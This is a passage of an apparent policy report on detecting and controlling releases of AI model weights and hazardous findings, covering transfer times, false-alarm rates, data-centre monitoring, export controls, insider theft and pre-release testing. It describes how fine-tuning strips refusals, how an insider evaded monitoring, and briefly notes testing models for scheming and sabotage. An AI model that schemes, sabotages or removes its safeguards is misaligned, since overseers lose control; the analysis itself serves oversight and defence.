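The sensors also detect the explosion itself, so the CTBTO learns of a test only after it has happened. This is tolerable for a test ban, because other governments can respond before the testing country has built many weapons, and the prospect of being caught may deter a country from testing. An alarm after a release of information may help limit the damage, but it cannot prevent the release.

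### Four requirements

These systems work because four conditions usually hold. The signal is large, because a significant quantity of nuclear material weighs kilograms or tonnes and a test shakes the ground in other countries. It is also distinctive, because few innocent activities involve plutonium or release the same mixture of radioactive gases as a test. Lead times are long, especially for low-enriched uranium, so inspectors can act on what they find. Inspectors also know where to look, because they have a list of declared sites. The test-ban network meets this last condition by covering the whole planet, which is affordable only because the signal travels so far.

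The table applies the four requirements to informational acts, with the two nuclear cases for comparison.

| Act | Large signal? | Distinctive? | Long lead time? | Known place to look? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting nuclear material | Yes, kilograms to tonnes | Yes | Days to a year | Yes for declared sites, no for secret ones |
| Testing a nuclear weapon | Yes, above about 500 tonnes of TNT | Usually | No, the sensors detect the explosion itself | Not needed, sensors cover the planet |
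| Publishing model weights after an announcement | No | Yes, the developer has named the file | Days or weeks, if the developer allows them | Yes, the developer and its chosen host |
| Leaking or stealing model weights | No | No, it resembles other large transfers | Minutes or hours | Only where the weights are stored |
| Publishing a hazardous finding | No | No, it resembles any other text | Months at a journal, none on a personal website | Journals, but not every website |
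| Sending a message from an existing dish | Only inside a narrow beam | No, it resembles radar or a spacecraft command | Minutes | Yes, there are few strong dishes |

Interstellar messages best meet the last requirement, because a regulator could list every organisation with a strong enough dish. But these dishes do other work every day, so having one shows only that an organisation could send a message. The 21 kilowatt-hours used to send the Arecibo message would not have been noticeable in the observatory's electricity bill.

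An announced release has a long lead time only if the developer provides one. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026) carried a live countdown to the release. A regulator with the necessary powers would have had eleven days to ask for test results. Nothing physical required the delay, so a developer in a greater hurry could have announced the model and published the weights on the same day.

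The notice given before a hazardous finding is published varies more than a single row can show. A peer-reviewed paper may spend months with editors and referees, as the H5N1 papers did, but an author who posts a manuscript on a personal website gives no notice. In both cases, people outside the laboratory would see no physical sign of the hazard, because a virology laboratory uses much the same equipment for a vaccine as for the result that worried the American advisory board.

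### The size of a release

The size of a model's file follows from the number of parameters and the number of bits used to store each one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot published them in a 4-bit format. Four bits are half a byte, so the parameters take up

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The download Willison recorded was 1.56 terabytes, about a tenth larger. The difference probably comes from scaling factors, which such formats store alongside each small group of numbers, and from parts of the model that developers usually keep at higher precision. Either size fits on a 2-terabyte memory card about the size of a fingernail.

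The time to send the file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the line in bits per second. A 1.4-terabyte file is 11.2 trillion bits. Sending it takes 3.1 hours at one gigabit a second, a speed many offices and some homes have. It takes 19 minutes at ten gigabits a second, which is common inside data centres, and 31 hours at 100 megabits a second.

If the first observable sign is the transfer itself, these times are the lead time. Even the shortest of the IAEA's conversion times, seven days, is more than fifty times as long as 3.1 hours. An official alerted at the start of a transfer on a one-gigabit line has about three hours to understand the alert, find out who is responsible and get somebody to stop the transfer. At ten gigabits, the transfer could be stopped in time only if the person watching already had the authority to cut the connection.

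A dangerous paragraph is far smaller. Five hundred words of plain text take up about three kilobytes, and 1.4 terabytes is nearly 500 million times as much. A one-gigabit line carries three kilobytes in 24 millionths of a second. Someone watching for unusual amounts of data might notice a copy of Kimi K3 leaving a building, but has no chance of noticing the paragraph, which is smaller than most of the emails sent from there every day. Its author can also repeat it in conversation.

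The IAEA's bookkeeping has no equivalent for files. A careful measurement can reveal that a kilogram of plutonium is missing from a store, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company could check its model weights the day after a theft and find them all present. The company can still learn something from a record of who opened or copied the file, but that record depends on the company's own computers having made it, whereas an inspector can weigh plutonium independently.

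### Ten thousand false alarms

A monitor might still try to pick out forbidden releases from ordinary transfers, using software that checks each transfer's size, its destination and the account that started it. But forbidden releases are so rare that even a very accurate detector can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that one transfer in ten million is a forbidden release. The detector catches 99 per cent of forbidden releases and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of innocent transfers, which would be very good for a system of this kind. Out of ten million transfers, one is forbidden, and the detector almost certainly catches it. The other 9,999,999 are innocent, and 0.1 per cent of them set off about 10,000 false alarms. The probability that any given alarm is real is therefore

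0.99 / (0.99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000.

If each alarm takes half an hour to check, the staff will spend 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's working time, on each real release. On a ten-gigabit line, they would also finish checking the real release eleven minutes after the transfer ended. The monitor could instead hold every flagged transfer until someone checked it. This would delay only one transfer in a thousand, which a company might accept on its own network. An internet provider would find it much harder to persuade its customers to accept the delay.

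Improving the catch rate makes almost no difference. Even a detector that caught every forbidden release would be right only once in about 10,000 alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in ten million, 10,000 times lower than in the example.

According to the IAEA's 2001 glossary, the agency usually sets the probability of a false alarm in its accounting tests at 5 per cent or less, to limit the number of discrepancies that inspectors have to investigate. That is up to fifty times the rate in the example, but it's workable because the number of tests is small. If inspectors ran 200 tests in a year, a 5 per cent rate would give them about ten false alarms, and they could investigate each one properly.

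The most effective change to the example is to watch fewer transfers. Suppose a monitor watches only the machines that hold the weights, and that they make 10,000 transfers a year, one of which is forbidden. The same detector then raises about eleven alarms, and one is real. This is somewhat optimistic, because engineers have legitimate reasons to move a model's files, and those transfers would look more like a release than a stranger's holiday videos do. But even if the false-alarm rate were ten times higher, the staff would have only about a hundred alarms to check each year.

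The frequency of forbidden releases is unknown and may be much lower than one in ten million. In a year without one, every alarm is false, and the staff learn nothing about whether the detector would have caught a real release. They are likely to trust it less each month. Nuclear inspectors can check their instruments by measuring known samples, and network monitors would need to stage harmless test releases for the same reason.

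### What the training of a model shows

A monitor could instead look at how a model is made. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. Developers don't have to publish such figures, so larger runs may exist.

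Epoch AI estimates that the training took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100s, which are specialised AI chips. To estimate the electricity used, it multiplies those hours by each chip's maximum draw of 700 watts, by 2.03 for the other equipment in the computers, and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, then takes three quarters of the result because chips rarely run at full power. This comes to about 310 gigawatt-hours. The training also cost about 490 million dollars and used about 750 million litres of water. These figures are rough because the number of chip-hours is based largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

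If 100,000 chips did all of Grok 4's training, they would have needed a little over a hundred days and drawn about 126 megawatts on average. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* gives a similar figure of over a hundred megawatts for the largest run to date. A laptop that draws 50 watts during a 3.1-hour upload uses about 0.16 kilowatt-hours, roughly one two-billionth of the electricity used to train Grok 4.

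Outsiders can observe a good deal of this. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project uses satellite images and building permits, and by September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which gives far more warning than an upload does. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, based partly on its cooling equipment, which is visible from above.

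None of this shows what the computers are doing. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing capacity probably does not go to frontier AI. Companies that train frontier models also use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs. A site may therefore draw a steady hundred megawatts for a year with no outward sign of when it started or finished training a particular model.

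Training leaves the same footprint whether the developer later keeps the model or publishes it, which matters even more for enforcement. Two companies could train identical models in identical buildings, after which one keeps the weights and sells access to a hosted service while the other uploads them for anyone to download. Until the day of the upload, their satellite images, electricity bills, chip orders and building permits would all match. A monitor could tell from this evidence that both companies are able to release a powerful model, but not whether either intends to.

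A possible exception is the capacity to serve customers. A company that plans to host its model for millions of people needs many chips after training ends, so a company with few chips might be more inclined to publish the weights. This would be a weak clue at best, because Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3 and also gives away the weights, and a company with few chips can rent more.

Intent can also change after training. Open weights have suited Beijing until now, but The Wire China (2026) argued that limits may have become necessary. If the government imposed them, a Chinese developer that had trained a model to publish it might have to keep it private. New owners or a shortage of money can also persuade a company to release a model it had meant to keep private. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can open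 a closed model at any time. Release therefore remains possible for as long as the weights exist, even though most of the footprint ends with training.

The IAEA also separates ability from intent. Its analysts work out the routes by which a country could obtain material for a weapon, and its 2022 glossary states that this involves no judgement about whether the country intends to follow any of them. The agency doesn't need that judgement because following a route requires steps that inspectors can check, such as removing fuel from a reactor. A developer can go from holding a model to publishing it without any comparable step. The evidence of its intentions is in contracts, emails and release plans, which an outsider can read only with permission or a legal order.

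### Whether watching production is enough

Someone who accepts all this can still argue that a monitor doesn't need to see the release. If only a few organisations in the world can train a dangerous model, and their buildings are visible from space, a government can act earlier by requiring them to register large training runs, protect the weights and give notice before publishing. Nuclear policy works in much the same way, by controlling uranium and plutonium.

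This is a strong argument, and the main reason to keep watching data centres. With a list of sites, a regulator can know whom to talk to years in advance, without access to anyone's private messages. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* presents satellite images as one of several methods for checking future AI agreements, partly because they don't depend on what companies choose to publish.

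The list is incomplete, though. If Epoch AI's 86 sites hold 44 per cent of the world's AI computing, more than half is elsewhere. Coverage is probably better for the largest training runs, because they need the largest buildings. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes finding sites through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media posts, and using satellite images mostly to study them afterwards. That works well while companies are keen to publicise their buildings. A monitor who relied on it for enforcement could, like the IAEA before 1991, carefully check the sites it knew about and miss others.

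Regulation at this stage also affects many models whose weights would never be released. A rule that stopped training to prevent a harmful publication would also stop a company that planned to offer its model only through a hosted service. A lighter rule, such as a duty to give notice before publishing, avoids this problem but depends on the company complying, and a monitor would get no warning from the physical footprint if it did not.

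The argument fails most directly when weights are stolen. The large footprint belongs to the company that trained the model, so a monitor who traces it finds the victim. When Meta's LLaMA weights appeared on 4chan in 2023, it was already public knowledge that Meta had trained them, but nothing about its data centres could have shown which of the people with authorised access was about to pass the file on.

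Training a model of a given size also takes up a shrinking share of the largest data centers. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site then operating could train more than twenty models on the scale of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, in a month, so each run would use less than 5 per cent of the site's monthly capacity. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027, with each using less than half a per cent. By then, outsiders will have little hope of distinguishing a training run that was among the largest in the world in 2023 from the site's other work.

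The same is likely to happen to today's largest runs. The computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If that continued for three more years, the largest run would use 125 times as much computing as today's largest. A regulator who sets a fixed threshold for registration will find more and more organisations above it. If the regulator raises the threshold each year to keep the list short, it will stop watching runs that it once considered dangerous. Monitoring training runs can therefore delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it. The delay may be very valuable if defenders use it, for example to repair software that the model could have attacked.

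Running a stolen or published model leaves some footprint. Notebookcheck suggests loading the whole of Kimi K3 on a machine like Nvidia's DGX B200, which has 1,440 gigabytes of memory on its AI processors. The download is slightly larger than that, so a user might need a second machine or a compressed version. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining them takes so much hardware and skill. But thousands of ordinary businesses own machines of this size, so owning one is not a sign of bad intentions. Many smaller models run on a home computer.

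Some knowledge can be produced without a special facility. The physicists who worked out in 1939 and 1940 that a reactor could run needed little more than paper. An inspector visiting the laboratory that made horsepox would have seen virologists doing genuine vaccine research. The physical footprint of such work is too small to monitor, and the first outsider who could notice anything is usually an editor, a funder or a colleague asked to read a draft.

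## Watching holders and channels instead of physical signs

A release needs someone who has the information and a channel for sending it to others. A monitor who can't see the act coming can watch the holders and channels, and can also ask the colleagues and editors who often hear about a release before it happens.

### Registers of holders

The simplest measure is a list of everyone who holds the information. For an unpublished AI model, that means the developer, any cloud company that stores the weights or runs the model, and any customer with a copy on its own machines. With the list, an enforcer knows whose security to check before a leak and whom to call after one, but not whether a holder has made an extra copy.

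A leak from the French company Mistral in January 2024 shows how a register can help. An anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and other users noticed that it behaved like Mistral's own models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and said that the copy was watermarked. A developer that gives each customer a differently watermarked copy can tell whose copy leaked. This may deter other customers from leaking, but it can't undo a leak that has already happened.

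It is harder to keep a register of people who know a finding. A laboratory can name the six people who ran an experiment, but the list grows whenever one of them gives a talk or sends a friend a draft. By the time the American advisory board asked for cuts to the H5N1 papers, Fouchier had already described his result at a conference. Even with a complete list, a laboratory can't tell who will talk. The managers of Los Alamos knew whom they employed, but some of those employees were Soviet informants.

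### Security levels for model weights

The research organisation RAND proposed a common scale for protecting weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each of the scale's five levels describes the attackers that a developer at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Resources RAND assumes they have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
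| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest state agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND advised developers to keep the weights on a few closely watched machines and give fewer staff access to them. It judged that no developer could yet reach security level 5, and that doing so would require help from government security agencies.

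Most developers of leading models now promise to secure their model weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies and finds this commitment in all but that of the Korean company Naver. The strength of the promises varies. Google DeepMind's policy recommended roughly level 2 for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, and level 4 for one that could replace a whole team of AI researchers. xAI claimed it could stop a motivated thief without state backing. Anthropic, which tightened its protections in May 2025, aimed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers.

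Anthropic's promise left out insiders who already had access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, but by excluding these insiders it had openly acknowledged a real difficulty, because they are the people best placed to leak a model. All of these claims are the companies' own, and outsiders can do little to check them.

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold its model weights, a measure that suits this problem well. If a company capped that traffic at 10 megabits a second, a 1.4-terabyte file would take 13 days to get out, compared with 3.1 hours on a one-gigabit line. That would give security staff time to investigate an alarm properly, and it is longer than the IAEA estimates it takes to turn plutonium metal into weapon parts. The cap would not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and a page of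 text would still pass through it in a fraction of a second.

RAND's security levels also measure only protection against theft, so a company that met level 5 could publish its model without breaching any of their requirements.

### Hosts, journals and preprint servers

People who release information usually want others to find it, so they tend to use a well-known channel. According to Just Security, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over one year from Hugging Face, an American company. American officials therefore have some influence over a main outlet for Chinese weights, even though they have none over the developers.

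A host could delay the first upload of any very large model until the developer supplied its safety tests. That would probably have caught WizardLM-2, whose team had forgotten a required test. It would have missed LLaMA, which first spread through BitTorrent. It would also miss many of the modified models that 10a Labs counted, because people had repackaged them to fit ordinary computers. If the check were slow, developers could move to another host, and those in China already have ModelScope.

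Journals receive findings months before the public does, and preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, receive them a few days before. bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, screens submissions for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk. But it receives thousands of papers a month, and the hazard may lie in a single step in a paper that only a specialist would recognise.

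Journals also decide separately, and two turned down the horsepox paper before a third printed it. If each journal had a 90 per cent chance of refusing a hazardous paper, an author willing to try ten would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one acceptance. Editors could warn one another about papers they had refused on security grounds, but every warning would tell more people where the hazard is.

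Radio is the easiest channel to watch, since few antennas can send a strong message and a regulator can list their operators.

### Which chokepoints export controls can reach

Export law governs what people may send abroad or disclose to foreigners, and governments have tried to apply it to AI models. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, 29 September), Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from open weights, but only at the right chokepoints, the places a technology has to pass through. Officials have recently tried to apply controls at several of these.

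The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule published in January 2025 by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of some closed models. JD Supra gives the threshold as 10²⁶ training operations, a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The rule exempted published weights, along with closed models weaker than the best published one. These exemptions suited a rule against smuggling, because nobody needs to steal a model weaker than one they can download for free. But they also meant that a developer could avoid the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights.

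The control was never tested in practice because BIS announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule formally removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control access to models that a company hosts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June ordering it to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all customers. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable came back on 1 July with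 extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions.

The order took effect quickly because Anthropic still controlled the weights. No order could have cut off access to Kimi K3 after its weights were released that July. But the order also cut off every American customer, though it was not meant to affect them, and the government never published the letter. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that export law developed around transfers of identifiable items, so it fits poorly with a service that anyone can call. He also warns that a series of private orders can in effect become a rule that nobody debated in public.

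MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wrote in August that the administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. If so, the review omits the models that developers cannot withdraw after release. American courts may ultimately decide whether any compulsory licence is allowed, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

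The rule of November 2026 shifted control back to computing power. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will supply more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 758 Nvidia H100 chips. Sellers must find out who rents from the data centres they supply, and if a data centre refuses to answer, BIS will presume that the seller knows of a violation.

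This threshold is low enough to cover large training runs. Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours to train, according to Epoch AI, so 758 H100s would need 37 years. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). At the same efficiency, 758 chips would need about a year and a half for that. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk, citing the White House, says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand. A licence requirement there might have delayed Kimi K3, but it can't affect the model now.

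A developer could stay under the rule's threshold by splitting its rentals among several unconnected data centres, though training one model that way would be difficult. The rule's text does not cover data centres in the United States. It also applies according to where a customer has its headquarters, so it treats a Chinese company that keeps its weights private the same as one that publishes them. The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, and Congress has not passed the bill that would have settled the matter.

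A Chinese government draft of 16 October 2026 would require Chinese developers to get a licence to export the weights of any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3, and none above the operations threshold. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* reports that people abroad could still use Chinese models through websites and apps under the draft. The public consultation ran until 15 November.

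One part of the Chinese announcement took effect immediately. Until the rules are final, exporters of the listed technologies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing weights. If so, China has created something close to a compulsory register of planned releases, though each developer has to judge whether its release counts. The draft also exempts anything already public, so announcing it gives developers a reason to release their largest models before the rules are final.

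A 2025 article in Tech Policy Press warned that broad export controls push developers towards other jurisdictions and make it harder for officials to see where models are going. An article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to check each user's identity, which would destroy open access, and would do little about misuse at home. That is a strong case against licensing every open model but a weaker one against a rule that covers only the few most capable models, though such a rule would still miss domestic misuse.

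Export law can also cover hazardous findings. As another article in Just Security explains, it applies to information needed to make or use controlled items, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. American export rules generally stop applying to unclassified information once somebody has made it freely available to the public, so an official who wants to use them has to act before publication. But Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be raising the risk.

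### Insiders, whistleblowers and reviewers

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, spent about a year from May 2022 copying confidential documents about the company's AI computers. According to the American indictment, he pasted the text into a notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which kept Google's monitoring software from noticing at the time. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Equipment that looks for unusually large transfers would not have detected his copying. It was more conspicuous that he was pitching his own AI company to investors in China while Google still employed him.

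A colleague who notices such things can also say what a file is, who means to release it and why that would be dangerous, often before any data has moved. California's Senate Bill 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks at AI developers, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. It also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous channel for reports. An engineer in another department who overhears a plan has less protection, and nobody will report a release that everyone in the company thinks is harmless.

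Staff monitoring can hinder whistleblowing, because someone about to leak weights and someone about to warn a regulator may both copy documents and write to outsiders. A company that records everything its employees send therefore needs to let them contact the authorities through a channel it cannot read.

Reviewers have helped when authors consulted them, as Turner consulted Szilard in 1940, but they can do nothing about authors who, like McMillan and Abelson, see no reason to ask.

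### Why a stated plan gives more warning than an instrument

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 gave about 85 times as much warning as detecting the first byte of the upload would have given on a one-gigabit line. Announcements come early because most people who release information lawfully want an audience. Developers announce models to attract customers, and scientists give talks to establish that they were first.

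Observers can also learn the purpose of a transfer from a statement, which is what instruments are worst at determining. When a network monitor detects 1.4 terabytes leaving a building, the transfer could be a backup, a delivery to a customer or a theft, and as the example of ten thousand false alarms showed, nearly all such transfers are innocent. A developer who announces that the weights will be public on the 27th has already explained the transfer.

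Relying on announcements works only while people don't expect trouble for making them. If every announcement led to a ban, developers would stop announcing their plans or would announce them on the day they publish. A duty to give notice would work best if most notices led to a few questions at most. California's law does not create such a duty, because it lets a developer publish its safety report at the same time as the model. Thieves won't give notice under any rule, so preventing theft requires guarding the weights.

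### The case for watching everyone

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers a world where measures like these would not be enough. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed in their effects), but none has been black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If nuclear weapons had needed only common materials and a little skill, he argues, millions of people could have destroyed a city, and a few of them would have wanted to. He thinks humanity escaped this by luck, because nobody knew beforehand that making a bomb would be hard.

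Bostrom argues that states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting in secret, that no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and that people's motives vary so much that somebody will use almost any weapon. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing under these conditions, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely. He thinks halting technological progress is hardly feasible, and changing people's motives won't be enough if a handful of exceptions can cause disaster. The remaining options are policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt in advance, and global governance strong enough to restrain states.

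To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a device that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that are always on. Software interprets the recordings and alerts a human officer when it detects something suspicious. He does not recommend building this now. He concludes that the possibility of a black ball gives people a reason to want the capacity for such policing, but that other considerations may outweigh that reason.

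His example is a person assembling a weapon, which a camera could see. A release of information would be much harder to catch. To stop a file, the system would have to inspect every large transfer and every disk, and because senders can encrypt files, it would have to search their computers before they did so. To stop a text, it would have to monitor everything people type and say, since a person can memorise a paragraph and repeat it in other words. It would also have to recognise hazardous findings that had never appeared before, which only a reader about as expert as the author could do. The system would end up holding a collection of the most dangerous ideas in the world.

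A much easier version has already failed to gain acceptance. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photographs with a list of known images of child abuse before uploading them to its cloud service. The phones only had to recognize copies of listed images, and Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion a year. Security researchers objected that governments could demand additions to the list. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

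The most serious objection to universal surveillance is abuse of power. A government that can stop every dangerous act can also stop every act of opposition, and whoever takes power after an election or a coup would inherit that ability. Bostrom accepts that building such a system creates a risk even if its builders don't intend to misuse it. Hanson's worry about a central power that locks in its own values applies fully here. Dangerous material can also leak from the watchers. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that almost certainly came from the US National Security Agency, and attackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack a month later.

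Even excellent software would make many mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, that would be about 8,000 people a day. Many of them would be virologists, reactor engineers and security researchers, because their ordinary work looks most like what the software is meant to detect.

Those researchers might also start to avoid subjects that attract attention. Jonathon Penney's 2016 study *Chilling Effects* compared traffic to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after news of mass American surveillance broke in June 2013. Traffic had been rising, but it dropped immediately after the news and then kept falling. Other events may explain part of the drop, and Wikipedia readers are not laboratory scientists. Still, the result suggests that people who have done nothing wrong read less about sensitive subjects when they think somebody is watching. In a field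 such as vaccine research, this avoidance would reduce safety as well as freedom.

Losing privacy is a harm even if no official ever misuses a recording. Bostrom replies that designers could limit what anyone sees. Several independent bodies would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would receive only the information needed for a given decision, with names removed where possible. These safeguards would reduce the danger of abuse, but they depend on the same institutions that critics distrust and on nobody changing the rules during an emergency.

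A narrower approach is to watch only the few people who hold something dangerous. A company could log the actions of the few hundred engineers with access to the weights of its most capable model. The engineers could accept this as a condition of the job, as people who handle nuclear material do. Everyone else would keep their privacy. The false alarms would be few enough for staff to investigate, and an outside auditor could check that the company wasn't reading more than it had agreed to.

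Supporters of Bostrom's argument can object that this works only while dangerous capabilities have few holders. His black ball is by definition something that many people can use, and watching a few hundred engineers would not stop it. They are right, but so far the technologies that come closest have not behaved like black balls. Building a nuclear weapon still takes a state's resources, and almost nobody has used biological weapons, for reasons that the Livermore workshop could not explain. While that remains true, universal surveillance would do its harm immediately to protect against a danger that may never appear. If the skill and equipment needed for a catastrophe kept getting easier to obtain, the case for universal surveillance would grow stronger, and a regulator would see the signs early as its register grew too long to watch everyone on it.

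## Testing a model before its weights are published

A regulator who wanted to use the eleven days before Moonshot published Kimi K3 would have needed to know what to ask for. Companies that train leading models usually test them for dangerous abilities, but many of their procedures rely on the company keeping control of the model afterwards. Tse and colleagues went through an earlier risk framework stage by stage to find where it relied on that control.

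A company that hosts a model puts filters around it, trains it to refuse dangerous requests, and tightens both when a customer gets past them. The company can reasonably count these protections when it tests the model, because they will remain after launch and it can repair them. Published weights come without the filters, users can train the refusals away, and the company can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Testers therefore have to estimate what the model could do after its most capable users have modified it, for as long as people run it.

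Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. Tse and colleagues report that this can weaken a model's safety training even when the examples are harmless. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own paperwork could remove some of the model's refusals without noticing.

### Measuring what the model can do

Testing starts with the unmodified model. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, tested two models called Inkling and Inkling-Small before publishing their weights in 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes tests of what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The company also tried the models on harmful requests in 17 languages, each paired with a harmless request that looked similar. Four outside organisations then got early access. FAR.AI,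 for example, tested whether the models would help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

Such results depend on the attacker the tester has in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes three main methods: automated tests, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task. A trial with students who have a free afternoon shows little about what a trained group could do in a year. Zhang proposes that developers first describe the attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. RAND's security levels similarly describe the attackers who might steal a model's weights. Time is especially important with open weights, because nobody can end an attacker's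 access by closing an account.

### Testing the model after worst-case adaptation

The developer then modifies its own model as a capable adversary would and runs the tests again, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. A cautious developer tests one version that no longer refuses and another trained to be as good as possible at the dangerous task.

Thinking Machines made versions of Inkling that complied with harmful requests. It reports that these versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and performed comparably to existing open-weight models. Its account includes no scores, so readers cannot tell how close the results were.

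Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the model to do as well as it could in biology and cybersecurity, and let the biology version search the web. They compared the results with other companies' open models and with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had judged to be below the "High" risk level in its safety policy. The adapted gpt-oss did worse than o3, which contributed to the decision to publish.

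Some of the scores were close. According to Zhang, the larger version of gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading hosted model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both open-weight models, did about as well. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

According to Zhang, the researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological risk. In their own, milder summary, they wrote that gpt-oss might marginally increase open models' biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. Both descriptions can be true, but a regulator who read only Zhang's might wonder why OpenAI released the model.

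The test has two weaknesses. When the best models all score close to the experts, it can barely distinguish them, and a stronger model could score much the same. It also measured tacit knowledge through an exam, which can cover only the part of a practical skill that people can put into words. A model might do well on the exam and still be of limited use to someone working in a laboratory.

Adaptation tests also depend on how hard the developer tries. A company that wants to publish has a reason to stop early, and a half-hearted attempt produces a reassuring score. An official who receives the result should ask how much computing and staff time went into the adaptation, who did it, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. It would be better still to give outsiders the weights and let them do the adaptation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly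 capable open-weight AI systems* calls this a full-access audit, and the institute's technical researchers rate it and curating the training data as the two most important measures for open weights.

These tests leave the developer with a more dangerous model than the one it means to publish. The developer has to guard that version at least as carefully as its best hosted model, and delete it when the work is done. The published report should also leave out the method, since officials need only the scores and how much effort it took to get them.

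### Comparing it with what is already public

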